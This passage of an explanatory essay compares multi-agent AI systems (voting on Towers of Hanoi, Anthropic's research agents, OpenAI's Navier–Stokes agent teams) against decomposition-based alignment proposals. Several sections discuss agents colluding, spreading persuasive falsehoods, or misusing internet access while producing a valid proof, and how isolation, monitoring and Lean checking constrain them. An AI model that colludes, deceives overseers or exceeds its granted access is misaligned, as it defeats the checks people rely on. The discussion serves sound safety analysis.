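| Lead required (*k*) | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 450 times less likely, so the system could complete a task about 450 times as long with the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success, a million steps need a lead of three and a billion need four.

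The projected cost was about $3,500. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, made sixteen times as many mistakes and needed a lead of six votes, but would have cost half as much. Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, and the smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-3B, got every trial move wrong.

Voting also works badly on long pieces of work, because two copies that each make thousands of moves will almost never produce the same list. The pieces therefore had to be short, though they could be longer than a single move. If the error rate per move stayed the same, the paper's cost formula implies that giving each agent ten moves would cost only about 2% more than giving it one, while giving each agent 10,000 moves would cost over a billion times more.

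### Mistakes that several copies share

The formula assumes that copies make mistakes independently. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini work out the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and it got none of them wrong both times. This is reassuring, but each run would have contained only about 22 mistakes, so the test could easily have missed a small amount of overlap.

Some mistakes did overlap in the full puzzle. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. This happened much more often when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Agents that wrote very long answers had usually become confused, and bad formatting was often a sign of the same problem. The final system discarded both kinds of answer and asked again, which removed many of the shared mistakes.

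Some shared errors remained. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the third peg, but some copies read that peg's list of disks from the wrong end, concluded that disk 14 was on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. The researchers could not explain why this position caused so much trouble when thousands of similar ones did not. If slightly more copies had misread the list, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win. A low average error rate is therefore not enough, because the right answer has to be the most popular one at every step.

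### What the agents received in advance

People supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves, so the agents only had to follow instructions. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate execution from insight, meaning coming up with plans and ideas. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, also describes the result as the execution of a known plan in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to find out how many steps in a row language models could complete reliably.

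The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether people or models can find a good way to split a hard problem. A small follow-up tested this with multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this with the parts. With enough votes, it solved every problem in a test set of pairs of five-digit numbers, and about 95% with six-digit numbers. Multiplication is a fairly easy case, since schools teach a standard way to split it.

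Meyerson and colleagues say the central open question is whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computing to find. Voting would also be harder on open-ended work, because two copies can propose the same plan in different words. The system would need a way to recognise that they agree, and that could also fail.

They expect the approach to be safer than building ever larger models. An agent with one small job needs little information and little power to act, which makes it easier to audit and contain. Running several agents independently on each step makes it harder for them to collude, and small models may lack the dangerous abilities of large ones.

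These are sensible reasons to prefer small units, but the experiment tested none of them. No agent tried to do harm, and identical copies can make the same harmful choice without communicating. The system was predictable mainly because people had written the strategy that every agent followed. Yudkowsky worried about groups that carry out a program none of their members understands. If the agents had to invent the program, its safety would depend on what they invented, even if each agent had only a small job.

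### A research team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which a model decides how to divide the work. A lead agent plans how to answer a user's question and creates other agents to search for different parts of the answer at the same time. Each has its own context and sends back only its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further, and a separate agent adds citations to the final report.

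A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the search, while the single agent ran one slow search after another and failed.

But the team also used far more computing. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. Some of the 90.2% gain would probably remain if both used the same number of tokens, since board members are easy to look up separately, but the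 test did not measure how much.

The lead agent delegated poorly at first, sometimes creating fifty searchers for a simple question. When it told searchers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others repeated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic found that the lead agent had to give each searcher a clear objective, an output format, advice on sources and tools, and limits to its task. Anthropic considered teams a poor fit for work in which agents depend on one another or need the same context, including most programming.

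A model scored each report on whether its claims matched the sources and whether it covered the question. People found problems that the automatic tests had missed, such as early versions preferring websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers. Anthropic mostly judged final results because different agents could take different valid routes to an answer. That is a reasonable way to build a product, but it is closer to outcome supervision than to the step-by-step checking that Ought wanted.

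### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

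OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It put groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Agents could send messages within their own group. Credit is disputed because two mathematicians had been working on closely related questions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release.

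One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The winning group, which had about 10,000 agents and received this help, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in a form that Lean could check. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

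OpenAI describes work divided mostly between alternative approaches, which makes recombination much easier. If one group tries to prove a statement and another tries to disprove it, nobody has to merge their conclusions. A failed approach wastes computing but does not invalidate a proof found by another group. The parts of the transit tree, by contrast, have to be combined, so a bad estimate of building costs can change the final choice.

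OpenAI does not explain how the 10,000 agents in the winning group divided the work, but they seem to have written at length between messages. In total, they used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, an average of one message for every 48,000 tokens, or roughly the length of a short novel. Ought's participants worked very differently, with fifteen minutes and one subquestion each.

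The agents were also capable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they ran on an advanced model that was not publicly available. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and switched to a further trained version during the work. People also made several of the most important decisions about how to divide the task. They chose the versions of the problem, included Euler as an easier case, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising.

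### One agent and one prompt

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent rather than from a team. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them did.

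Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, or roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. They consider at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They estimate very roughly that each result took between one and twenty million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. That is too few tokens to run anything like the Navier–Stokes team, which used at least 6,500 times as many on one problem.

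OpenAI had reported a similar result on a smaller scale that summer. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens for finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000.

These results show that a strong enough model can solve many research problems without anyone dividing them up first. The model may still have proved the parts of a long proof one at a time, but it had access to the whole problem throughout and could change one part when another failed. Wentworth and Harth both thought that people need this freedom on hard problems, and that isolated workers lose it. The results don't show that a single agent could have solved Navier–Stokes, because the problems were different and OpenAI has not reported giving one agent the same amount of computing.

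### How close each system comes to the proposal

| System | How strong were the units? | What did each unit see? | Could a person check each step? | What checked the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | Weak | One move, with the full position and the strategy | Yes, but there were over a million | The known solution |
| Anthropic's research system | Strong for 2025 | One part of the search; the lead agent saw the findings | Often, by reading the sources | A model's scores and human testers |
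| Navier–Stokes | Stronger than any public model | A version of the whole problem, and messages from its group | Not across 130 billion tokens | Lean |
| Single-prompt mathematics | An advanced unreleased model | The whole problem | Only with expert knowledge | Lean, for 42% of the results |

Only the Towers of Hanoi experiment gave weak agents pieces of the problem that anyone could check, and people supplied the plan. None of the systems that solved research problems worked in the way the alignment proposal requires. The Navier–Stokes agents are good evidence that many strong agents can work together productively, as Christiano and colleagues assumed copies of a model could. They are much weaker evidence that working on small pieces would be enough to solve such problems.

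OpenAI also controlled its agents differently. In Ought's design, people would understand and approve the steps, whereas OpenAI isolated its agents from the outside world and monitored them as they worked, as it does when testing other advanced models. These safeguards can limit the damage a badly behaved agent does, but they don't require anyone to understand its reasoning.

### Why a proof checker makes combination safe

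People could trust the Navier–Stokes result without reading 130 billion tokens because Lean checked the proof. A large proof in Lean usually depends on many smaller statements, called lemmas. Each lemma has an exact meaning, so an agent can use it without knowing how another agent proved it. Lean accepts the final theorem only when every lemma it depends on has a complete proof and the theorem follows from them.

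Checking each step with Lean makes a long task more likely to succeed. A task with 100 necessary steps, each right 99% of the time, usually fails without such checks. But if the steps are lemmas, Lean identifies the faulty proofs, and other agents can retry them. If attempts are independent, proving all 100 lemmas takes about 101 attempts on average. If every agent makes the same mistake on one lemma, the theorem remains unproved, but Lean does not accept a faulty proof.

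Persuasive falsehoods, a danger in an HCH tree, also stop mattering, because persuasion can't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. The agents therefore don't have to be trustworthy for the theorem to be true. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, expects this kind of work to grow into "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines would divide up a task, with people doing the creative parts and AI most of the technical work.

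The timing of the check also matters. OpenAI says the agents first found an ordinary written proof, which another model then translated into Lean. So for most of the 88 hours, the agents may have had to judge one another's ideas without a formal check. Systems such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and WybeCoder check the parts in Lean as they go, which catches mistakes before other agents build on them.

### What the checker leaves to people

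Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Small differences are easy to miss. For instance, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. Reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the proof, which makes oversight much easier. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

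Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results. The rest needed experts to read and check the arguments. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues list another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Even so, a company that can produce hundreds of results at once can easily produce them faster than experts can read them.

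Checking a proof also doesn't show what else the agents did, which is Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem again. Lean would accept a valid proof from an agent that had misused its internet access while producing it, so isolation and monitoring remain necessary even when the answer is certainly correct.

Few other tasks have a check as strong as Lean. Programs come closest, because developers can test them and sometimes prove that they meet a specification, though the specification may omit something users need. A research report can have accurate citations and still miss the most important source. The hard questions in a safety assessment are how relevant each experiment is and which assumptions the experiments share, and neither can be settled by proving a formal statement.

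In the transit example, a proof checker could confirm that the costs add up and that one design is cheaper under stated assumptions. It could not confirm how many people will ride the trams or whether the city has listed everything its residents care about, and it could not decide how much a quiet street is worth. Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for questions like these.
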